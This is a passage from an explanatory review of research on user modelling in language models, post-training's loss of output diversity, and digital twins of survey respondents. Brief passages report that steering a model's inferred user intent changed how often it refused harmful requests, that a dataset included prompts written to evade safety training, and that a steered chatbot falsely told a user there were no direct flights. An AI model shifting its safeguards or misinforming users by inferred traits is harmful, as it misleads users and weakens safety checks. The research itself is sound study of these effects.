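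Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that such a score means little until we know how well a method could do without looking inside the model. In October 2026, Garg published a test of this on the same conversations, using a classifier that only counted short sequences in the text. It scored 92% to 98%, about as well as the probes. The invented users had been written to display their traits, so anything that preserved the text would also have preserved evidence of those traits.

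Garg proposes a way of putting probe scores in perspective:

$$\text{share of headroom recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the simple text classifier's score, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. If the floor is 96% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 97% has recovered a quarter of a four-point gap. Other probes do well by this standard. Some researchers trained a probe to detect true statements, using sentences about which of two numbers is larger, and tested it on sentences about Spanish translations. It scored 97%. A text classifier trained on the same number sentences scored 49% on the translations, no better than chance, so the probe recovered 94% of the gap.

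Garg's criticism applies to the scores for user traits, not to probes in general. Those scores neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user. Karvonen's chess probe is open to a similar doubt, because a program that only counted blunders might also separate weak players from strong ones. Karvonen's changes to the model's play are therefore more convincing evidence than the probe.

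Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, which startled some participants. But guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34 (which the probes counted as "adult"), and 11 were women.

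The researchers' attempts to change the chatbot's answers are better evidence. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the chatbot's activations towards one group and then towards a contrasting one, and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two groups. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with about half for guessing. Some of the changes were disturbing. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low wealth it said there were no direct flights.

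Garg didn't test these changes, and word counts can't explain them. They show that the chatbot's activations contain directions that move its answers towards what it would tell a poorer or younger user, but not that the chatbot normally places real users along those directions. A direction may also stand for something broader than the user. Pushing towards "cheap" or "simple" might produce the same answers as pushing towards "this user is poor" or "a child".

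### Changing what a model infers about its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to avoid some of these problems by starting from the model's own guesses about users. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts that people or programs had written to get round a model's safety training. The questions covered 13 traits, including income, political views, mood and whether the user meant well. The researchers treated the model's probabilities for the options as its guess. They didn't need to know the right answers, because they were studying what the model inferred, whether or not it was correct.

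They then looked for a small set of numbers that contained these guesses. One copy of the model read the conversation. The researchers compressed its activations, *h*, into 128 numbers, *v*, and added them to the activations of a second copy, which saw only the question about the user:

$$v = A\,h_{\text{first copy}} \qquad\qquad h'_{\text{second copy}} = h_{\text{second copy}} + B\,v$$

The researchers trained only *A* and *B*, which are tables of weights. Training adjusted them until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the model did when given the whole conversation. Since the second copy was never given the conversation, any information it had about this particular user had to come through the 128 numbers.

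To change what the model inferred about the user, the researchers moved these numbers from the average for one group towards the average for another, for example from male to female. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted trait. A comparable change computed directly from the full activations flipped 21%, and a random change of the same size flipped 13%. The method also beat the alternatives in two other models, but by smaller margins.

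The 78% partly reflects the design, since the researchers had trained the numbers to control answers to exactly these questions. The changes in other behaviour matter more. The same prompt could produce a different film recommendation or a story with a different protagonist. Changing whether the model took the user to mean well also changed how often it refused harmful requests.

The edits were not very precise, since changing one trait also flipped 37% of the model's answers about the other traits. Some of this may be because the model has learned which traits go together in people, as in the experiments on insecure code, where a saboteur's other traits appeared too. Four of the 13 traits, including good intentions and trust in AI, lay along nearly the same direction, as if the model mostly distinguished friendly users from hostile ones.

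Holmov and colleagues also found that the models' representations of different users were very similar. They estimate that only about 20% of the representation was specific to the user, while the rest describes a kind of default user. This combination resembles the partial pooling that Shalizi describes. Probes showed that the default user in all three models was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, though only "well-meaning" had high confidence. The researchers think the conversations they used probably shaped this default.

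The experiment also gives a reason to distrust results from artificial users. The researchers trained another set of probes on prompts in which users stated their traits outright. On similar prompts, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 for Llama 3.1. On natural conversations, they scored only 0.43 at recovering what the model inferred about the user, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70.

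A model's guess about a user can affect its answers even when the guess is wrong. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions for dresses because the chatbot had misidentified him as a woman. Kimi's poor scores on real conversations suggest that such mistakes could be common when a model has only one short conversation as evidence.

Thirteen traits with two to six options each allow about 2.8 million combinations, but the traits overlap so much that the real number of distinctions must be far smaller. The training also doesn't push the 128 numbers to separate two users if the model would answer all 13 questions the same way for both. If Alice and Carol are both middle-income, apolitical and in a good mood, this method could miss whatever else the model has inferred about them.

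## How post-training narrows the range of voices

Pretraining penalizes a model whenever it gives too little probability to something an unusual person wrote. Post-training removes most of that penalty. The model learns instead from replies that somebody chose or scored highly, and training for a high score can turn a small majority into a very large one.

### How a slight majority takes over

In the usual form of reward training, a second model, called the reward model, gives each reply a score. It has learned to do this from people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers then train the language model to earn a high average score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the probabilities it started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the best possible trade-off:

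$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a possible reply and *r*(*x*, *y*) is its reward. The starting probabilities are *p*-base, although the starting model isn't always strictly a base model, because reward training often begins after some instruction tuning. The number *β* is the strength of the training, and a larger *β* gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. Training multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

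Suppose people ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near their ageing parents. The starting model recommends the job 55% of the time, and that answer gets 0.1 more reward than advice to stay.

| Strength (*β*) | Take the job | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

A strength of 10 multiplies the odds of 55 to 45 by *e*, or about 2.72, which gives 77 to 23. A strength of 50 multiplies them by about 148. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) discuss a penalty light enough to correspond to a strength of 1,000, where in practice a single answer remains. They argue that even an algorithm that reached its target perfectly would produce this loss of variety. They also point out that training doesn't change the ratio between two replies with equal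 rewards, so a correct but unusual proof stays as rare, relative to the standard one, as it was before.

A reward gap of 0.1 represents only a slight majority of the raters' choices. The standard reward model treats the gap between two replies as the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so a gap of 0.1 means that the first reply wins 52.5% of comparisons. Those comparisons could come from 1,000 people of whom 525 would always take the job and 475 would always stay, or from 1,000 people who hardly care and choose the job slightly more often. Once developers pool the comparisons, the reward model learns the same gap from both groups. Strong training then produces a model that advises nearly everyone to take the job, even if almost half the raters were firmly against it.

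Raters can also favour the majority when they don't disagree with each other. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to call a reply more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people's general liking for familiar text, though the pairs were matched only on correctness, so some of the likelier replies may have been clearer. Training on a reward that includes a bonus for likelier replies raises each starting probability to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as a low temperature. With a power of 5, the 55/45 split becomes 73/27, even though no rater prefers either answer for its content.

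The formula treats every prompt separately. A request for the best case for staying near one's parents is a different prompt from the neutral question, and it can have different rewards. In the ideal calculation, training on the neutral question wouldn't affect the reply to this request. But a real network uses the same weights for both, so training on one can change the reply to the other, and we can't use the formula to predict by how much.

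### Where in training the variety goes

Reward isn't the only cause of the narrowing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with saved copies from each stage of training. They had the 7-billion-parameter versions write 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks, then measured how far apart the replies were in meaning. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

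| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think, the version that reasons step by step, lost most of its variety before any reward training. It had learned from about 2.3 million worked answers, all written by two other AI models, which filled the role of Karpathy's "average data labeler." Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and trained on answers from a wider set of sources. It regained some variety, but preference training then removed much of it.

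A model that accurately matches a narrow set of examples will be narrow because of the examples, not the cross-entropy loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

Other studies put the main loss elsewhere. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found training on example answers preserved variety, while preference training destroyed it. Zhang and colleagues found losses at both stages when they asked versions of Tülu 3, another open model, to continue poems. The base model scored 45.4% on their measure of variety, compared with 20.8% after training on examples and 10.8% after preference training. Probably no single stage is responsible, since each can reduce the variety left by the one before it.

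Developers want some of this narrowing. A base model's answers to a programming problem vary partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained, so nearly all of the drop came from removing mistakes. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

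On questions about values, which have no correct answers to filter by, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. For stories, both finished versions lost 63% on one measure, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads only one story therefore gets a better one, but a thousand people who each ask for a story get stories that are more alike.

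Post-training can narrow the output of large models more than that of small ones. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and compared features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the order reversed among post-trained models. Springer and colleagues suggest that a large model fits its post-training examples more closely and so copies their narrow range.

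### Predicting people in psychology experiments

Variety in stories is only indirect evidence about how well a model predicts people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of hundreds of psychology experiments written out as text, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each record covers one participant's session from the instructions to the last response.

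In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another key if it wasn't. A participant in the sample record correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane", which is a word. A model that predicts this person well has to allow for the mistake. The researchers gave models the session up to each response and calculated the loss on the participant's actual response.

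Researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, using participants they had set aside for testing. The base model predicted responses better in almost every direct comparison. The average gap, expressed as an effect size, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By convention even 0.2 is a small effect, so post-training made the predictions slightly but very consistently worse. The best model was the base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, which had an average loss of 1.557, the same as giving every response a probability of about 21%.

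The gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, but post-training undid more of that gain.

Overconfidence is at most part of the explanation. People are inconsistent, so a post-trained model that assigns 99% probability to the most likely response is penalized heavily whenever someone does something else. If post-training only made the model overconfident, it would still pick the most likely response as often as the base model does. But post-trained models were also less accurate on experiments with a fixed set of choices, so post-training had changed which responses they predicted as well as how confident they were.

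Post-training did the most damage in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model learns people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from their writing, and that post-training replaces these with correct answers.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. Base models did better by nearly ten to one in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. Post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the longer games. People's behaviour is closer to textbook theory before they have a history with each other. After that they retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, which base models predicted better.

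These lottery results seem to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training hurt predictions in every domain, including risky choices. The results may differ because many Psych-201 sessions contain a long run of one person's choices, so a model can predict much better by adapting to that person.

Post-training on human choices improved predictions of people, although training models to be good assistants made predictions worse. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model that researchers had trained further on human choices from an earlier, smaller collection. Centaur predicted people better than its base model on experiments it hadn't trained on, with an average effect of 0.28.

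#### Why describing the participant didn't help

Many researchers try to make a model imitate someone by describing the person first. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each session, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, and any available diagnosis or questionnaire answers. The interview made almost no difference, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 across models, and base models gained no more than post-trained ones. It didn't help even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age.

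The study's design makes it hard to tell whether this result counts against the idea that models can predict individuals. The models' input already included everything the participant had done so far in the session, and an average participant gave about 125 responses. In the email example, three earlier sign-offs gave the model most of the benefit of knowing the writer's type. After fifty of a person's choices in a gambling game, a model can already predict how she gambles, so adding that she is 35 and Dutch may not improve its predictions.

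An average over whole sessions could therefore hide a real benefit on the first few responses. It is also possible that age and nationality predict very little about how someone plays a gambling game, whether or not the model has the person's earlier responses. Scoring only the first response of each session would help separate these explanations. Psych-201 establishes only that a description adds almost nothing when the model already has those earlier responses.

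### Losing the other point of view

A strong default needn't be a problem if users can change it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. They distinguish two kinds of damage: default collapse, in which a model gives one point of view whenever the prompt doesn't specify another, and steerability loss, in which it can no longer adopt another even when the prompt asks for it.

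To separate the two, they trained models on one-sided answers and tested them during training. Each question was about an everyday decision and had two reasonable answers, from opposite ends of one of six cultural scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each scale, they trained some copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end and other copies towards the opposite end. They kept all the questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

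When trained on example answers, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions long before they had seen all the training data once. This happened at both ends of all six scales, even where a model had leaned the other way before training. The trained leaning also spread to the topics of work and family. The persona selection model would predict this, since every individualist answer is evidence that the Assistant is an individualist.

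The researchers then told the models which principle to follow, such as putting personal choice first. Before training, the models could follow either side's principle. As training went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever principle the prompt named. The two reward-based methods tested had the same effect, and it got worse at higher *β*. So the damage spread from neutral questions to explicit requests, although the ideal formula doesn't require this.

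A model that doesn't follow such a request might be unable to identify the answer the principle calls for, or it might be able to identify it but still give its usual answer. Dierking and colleagues call these cases "can't" and "won't". To distinguish them, they showed the model the same question and principle but asked only which answer matched. They counted a failure to follow both principles as a "won't" if the model could match both to their answers, and as a "can't" if it couldn't.

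Most failures were of the "can't" kind, but the test doesn't quite show that the models had lost the concept of collectivism. A model that has learned to pick the individualist option in any question of this form will also fail the matching test, whatever information about collectivism it retains. Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list, although they lost this ability too with more training.

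Dierking and colleagues took Llama models whose scores on both tests had fallen almost to zero and trained them briefly on the matching task alone. Both scores then rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their one-sided default. A few updates could hardly have taught them six cultural scales from scratch, so they probably still had much of that knowledge. The researchers warn that the two tasks have similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that kind of prompt.

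Commercial assistants don't get training this lopsided, since theirs mixes many goals. But Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found a milder version of the effect in released models. They compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on tasks where the model has to adapt to examples in its context, such as one person's earlier opinions. Accuracy was significantly worse after post-training in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, post-trained models used examples at least as well as base models did.

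Sorensen and colleagues then tried a different kind of post-training. They gave base models many sets of varied human answers, often with all the answers in a set from one person, and trained them to predict each answer from the earlier ones in the set. On new multiple-choice tasks, these models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Post-training can therefore preserve or even improve a model's ability to adapt if developers train for it.

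### A voice that isn't the human average

If post-training simply favours the majority, finished assistants should sound like the most typical person. Parikh (2026) tested this in *The One-Word Census* by asking models to name a tree, a tool or a fruit in one word. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models. By October, he had put 96 such prompts to 105 models, usually eight times each.

"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. When models were asked to pick any word at all, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Answers other than the favourite were often the same runner-up. For condiments other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

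Parikh could compare the models with people for 20 of the categories, using an older study in which American students listed examples of each. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies but only 36% of the students' first answers. Among the students, 31% listed "oak" first. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the students wrote lists and the models gave single words.

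The models also favoured different answers from the students. In the 14 categories where Parikh had the full human results, the two groups shared a favourite in only 5, counting one vote per model. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but models named it only 3 times in 828 replies. Two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, but models named it only twice in 820 replies. The models' favourite was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories, so they weren't simply repeating common words.

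Some habits come from particular training data. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Parikh found that the base version of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After training on example answers, the model picked it 14% of the time, more often than any other word.

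Despite this broad agreement, assistants differ in some of their answers. Claude Fable 5 answered gouda for cheese and mango for fruit eight times out of eight, while most models said cheddar and apple. Models from the same company also shared rare answers more often than chance would explain. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 with the same original pretraining but different later training had different most common answers in 40 of the 96 categories. One was among the most unusual models in the census, while the other was fairly conventional.

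An assistant's voice is therefore an average only in a loose sense. It is uniform across users, which fits the aggregate view, but a person who answered all these questions the way an assistant does would be unusual. The voice reflects a particular company's choices and sometimes accidents in a particular dataset.

### How much is gone and how much is only the default

A post-trained model that answers in a uniform voice may still be able to write like many different people. Changing the prompt while keeping the weights the same can test this, because any variety that comes back must still have been in the model.

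Zhang and colleagues asked models for several replies at once, each with its probability, instead of a single reply. When they asked directly for a US state, the models mostly named states like California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list with probabilities, the numbers came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. The model still contained a reasonable record of how often people mention each state, even though its single replies didn't reflect it.

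In the poem experiment, the Tülu model after preference training kept 23.8% of the base model's variety when researchers asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8% when they asked for several poems with their probabilities. The second request therefore recovered more than half of the variety that had seemed lost. The rest may no longer be in the weights, or a better prompt might recover it.

But a model can vary its output without reproducing a range of people. When it writes five poems in a row, it can use the first four to make the fifth different. Parikh found something similar when he asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. They gave three times as many different answers as before, but they had mostly moved from one standard answer to two others, durian and rambutan, which made up 78% of the replies.

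Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic. When they switched off the Think model's step-by-step reasoning, almost none of the lost variety returned, and they concluded that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem on their own. But switching off reasoning is only one such change, and they didn't try prompts like Zhang and colleagues'. Springer and colleagues found that prompts asking for varied stories narrowed the gap between post-trained and base models but didn't close it.

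Researchers can also increase variety by changing a finished model's weights directly. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested models on naming words that were as unrelated to each other as possible. Each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its answers, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families tested. A small adjustment to the weights reduced the top ten's share by about 10 percentage points. Like the repair of the one-sided Llama models, this result suggests that a good deal of the variety survives post-training but doesn't appear in response to ordinary prompts.

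Base models also lean towards the common answers. Parikh gave Olmo's base model a short list of the answers that the 105 models gave most often in each category. The base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, and training on example answers left that figure unchanged. But the training raised that answer's share of the 32-billion-weight model's answers from 23% to 54%, though part of the rise came from learning to answer the question at all.

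Sorensen and colleagues found a similar split when models predict one person. They gave models a participant's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and had them predict the next one. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% for the base version of Gemma 3 to 40.4% for the post-trained version. But the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, equivalent to the probability of the person's real answer falling from 22% to under 2%. Qwen3 showed the same pattern, while Llama 3.1's loss rose only slightly. After post-training, Gemma and Qwen could still pick out a person's most likely answer almost as well as before, but they gave it far too much probability and left almost none for the other answers that person might give.

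## Whether models can predict a particular person's answers

Researchers and companies already use language models in place of people in surveys. In the simplest version, the model gets a short description of an imaginary person, such as a voter's age, race and political party. A digital twin is a model that gets much more information about one real person, usually an interview or a long record of their answers, and has to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers can ask the real person the same questions, so digital twins allow a direct test of individual fidelity, which is how well predictions match the way a particular person's answers differ from the average answer to each question.

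### Twins built from interviews and questionnaires

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's context and had the model answer as that person. In the 2024 version of the study, the model reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

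The researchers have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and added more comparisons:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. People's own consistency was 79.5%, so this would score 75% by the standard behind the 85% figure. Adding demographics raised accuracy by only about a point, much as descriptions of the participants added almost nothing in Psych-201. But the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency. This is good evidence that a model can predict individuals, rather than just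 types, if it gets enough information about them. With demographics alone, the model's answers agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With the full record, they agreed with that simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

Some of these predictions were easy. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the rest and clues to the answer for about four in ten more. A full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

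The full record didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). When people made the choices again, their own answers differed by 0.21. Park and two of the other researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

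Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported the other well-known favourable result in *Twin-2K-500*. They had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions, including personality scales, reasoning tests and questions about money. They built a twin of each participant from most of these answers and held back 88 questions, which came from classic experiments on judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The twins predicted the held-back answers with 71.7% accuracy. When the participants answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

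This score gives partial credit. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin gets 83%. Random guessing scored 59.2%.

### What a high score can hide

Suppose four people answer a question with 60, 70, 80 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Predicting 70 for all of them is off by 5 points on average, which would count as 95% accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish the person who answered 60 from the person who answered 80.

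In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers then compared digital twins that had each person's full record with simpler simulations.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
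|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

A model that knew nothing about the participants was only 1.4 points less accurate than one that had read 500 of their answers. The second column of scores takes one question at a time and measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. On this measure the full record clearly helped, but 0.20 is still low. If the answers followed bell curves, a correlation of that size would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, and tossing a coin would do so 50% of the time. (The correlation is slightly above zero even without personal information, presumably because some studies showed different people different versions of a question.)

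A correlation can also mislead if researchers calculate it across questions instead of people. Nearly everyone would rate a free holiday above a parking fine, so a model that predicts the average rating for each will match the pattern of almost any person's answers, even if it can't tell two people apart. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' 2024 study reported a much higher correlation than theirs partly because it calculated the correlation across questions.

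Twins can also reproduce the result of an experiment without predicting its participants' individual answers. In a classic framing experiment, people are more willing to gamble when the options are described as losses rather than gains. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Twin-2K-500 version in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*. The framing shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But among people who read the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003.

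The median correlation across twelve such experiments was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' answers showed the average effect in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues calculate that even in this experiment, adding an unlimited number of twins' answers would improve precision only about as much as recruiting 7% more people.

### Separating the person from the question

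Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, give the most detailed account of what twins get right and wrong. They treat each answer as a sum:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \underbrace{\text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal}}_{\text{stable}} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose the average rating of coriander is 60 out of 100 and Alice gives it 25, which is 35 points lower. Perhaps 5 of those points come from her habit of rating everything low (the person signal), 25 from a lasting dislike of coriander (the person-by-item signal), and 5 from her mood that day (noise). If someone asked her again a month later, the best guess for her rating would be 30.

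To measure individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, and square the correlation between the two results:

$$R^2 = \operatorname{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\;\; \hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i\right)$$

Here *z* is person *p*'s answer to question *i*, *ẑ* is the model's prediction and *z̄* is the item mean. The score is the share of the variation in people's deviations from the item mean that the predictions can explain. A model that predicts the item mean for everybody scores zero, however accurate those predictions are.

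They applied the score to predictions by earlier researchers, including Peng and Toubia and their colleagues, and to predictions from models those researchers had released. They also calculated how accurate it would be to ignore the person and predict the item mean, which is the average of other people's answers to the same question. The accuracy measure varies between rows, so each model should be compared only with the item mean beside it.

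| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again, compared with 89.0% for the twins. A model could therefore get the high relative score that Toubia and colleagues reported without knowing anything about the individual. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 studies that used such simulations. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none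 reported the item mean's accuracy.

This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the item mean comes from hundreds of real people's answers to the question, while the models had to estimate that average. A researcher with a brand-new question wouldn't have the item mean either. Some of the models' lower accuracy therefore comes from misjudging the population rather than from failing to tell people apart. This problem affects the last column less, but it still has some effect. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the model's own average from its predictions instead of the human average, the 4.4% in the first row rose to 5.7%.

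The small signal that remains is about the person. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the explained share rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Ahn and colleagues then randomly shuffled the predictions within each study, so that each participant's answers were compared with predictions made for someone else. In 10,000 shuffles, the explained share never exceeded 0.04%.

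### How much there was to predict

A low score might mean only that people answer inconsistently, since a model can't predict somebody's passing mood. This can be checked with Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable and the rest was noise. The model explained 5.3% of the variation, about a twelfth of what a perfect predictor could have explained.

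Most of the stable part, 54.8 of the 61.2 points, came from lasting reactions to particular questions. General habits, such as rating everything low, made up the other 6.4. The model recovered about a third of the part from general habits but only a tenth of the part from reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the latter, which shows how much was predictable in principle. However, the model never saw those earlier answers, and a twin is only needed for questions the person hasn't already answered.

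The model did much better on policy questions than on others. On ten questions about support for particular policies, it recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of question-specific variation, or about a quarter. On 29 other questions, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than 1%. The records included each person's political party and ideology, which are useful for predicting views on policy but are probably little help in predicting how someone will react to a puzzle about probabilities.

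This suggests that the records may lack the information the model would need. Ahn and colleagues tested this by fitting a ridge regression, a standard method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the facts in a record. It explained 9.0% of the variation in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. Both figures are far below 61%, so much of what is stable about people's answers may be missing from the records, or at least not be in a form that a weighted sum can capture.

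The regression still explained two to three times as much as the language model with the same records. It had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers which facts mattered for each question, while the model had to work this out from general knowledge. But its better results show that the records contained some useful information that the model didn't use. Missing information and poor use of information both seem to limit the model's predictions, and these experiments can't establish precisely how much each one matters.

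The same explanation helps explain why Park and colleagues got better results. Their twins predicted attitudes from other attitudes and from long conversations about people's lives, so the context often contained something closely related to the question, whereas Toubia and colleagues' twins had to predict behaviour in experiments from personality scores. Park and colleagues also used a much newer model, but a newer model was not enough by itself in Peng and colleagues' studies, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation than GPT-4.1 did.

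### Training a model on people's answers

Fine-tuning a model on human answers made its individual predictions worse in both cases where Ahn and colleagues could compare the model before and after. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. Before this training, its predictions for a typical question were only 63% as spread out as people's answers. Afterwards the figure was 93%, so the simulated population looked more realistic. However, the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, because the model gave more varied answers but often assigned them to the wrong people. The drop was larger, from 5.7 points to 0.5, for a version of GPT-4.1-mini that Toubia and colleagues had lightly trained on 500 people.

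Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, and its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude's. When they trained it with demographics instead of full records, it reached only 62.2%, so the gain depended on rich information about each person.

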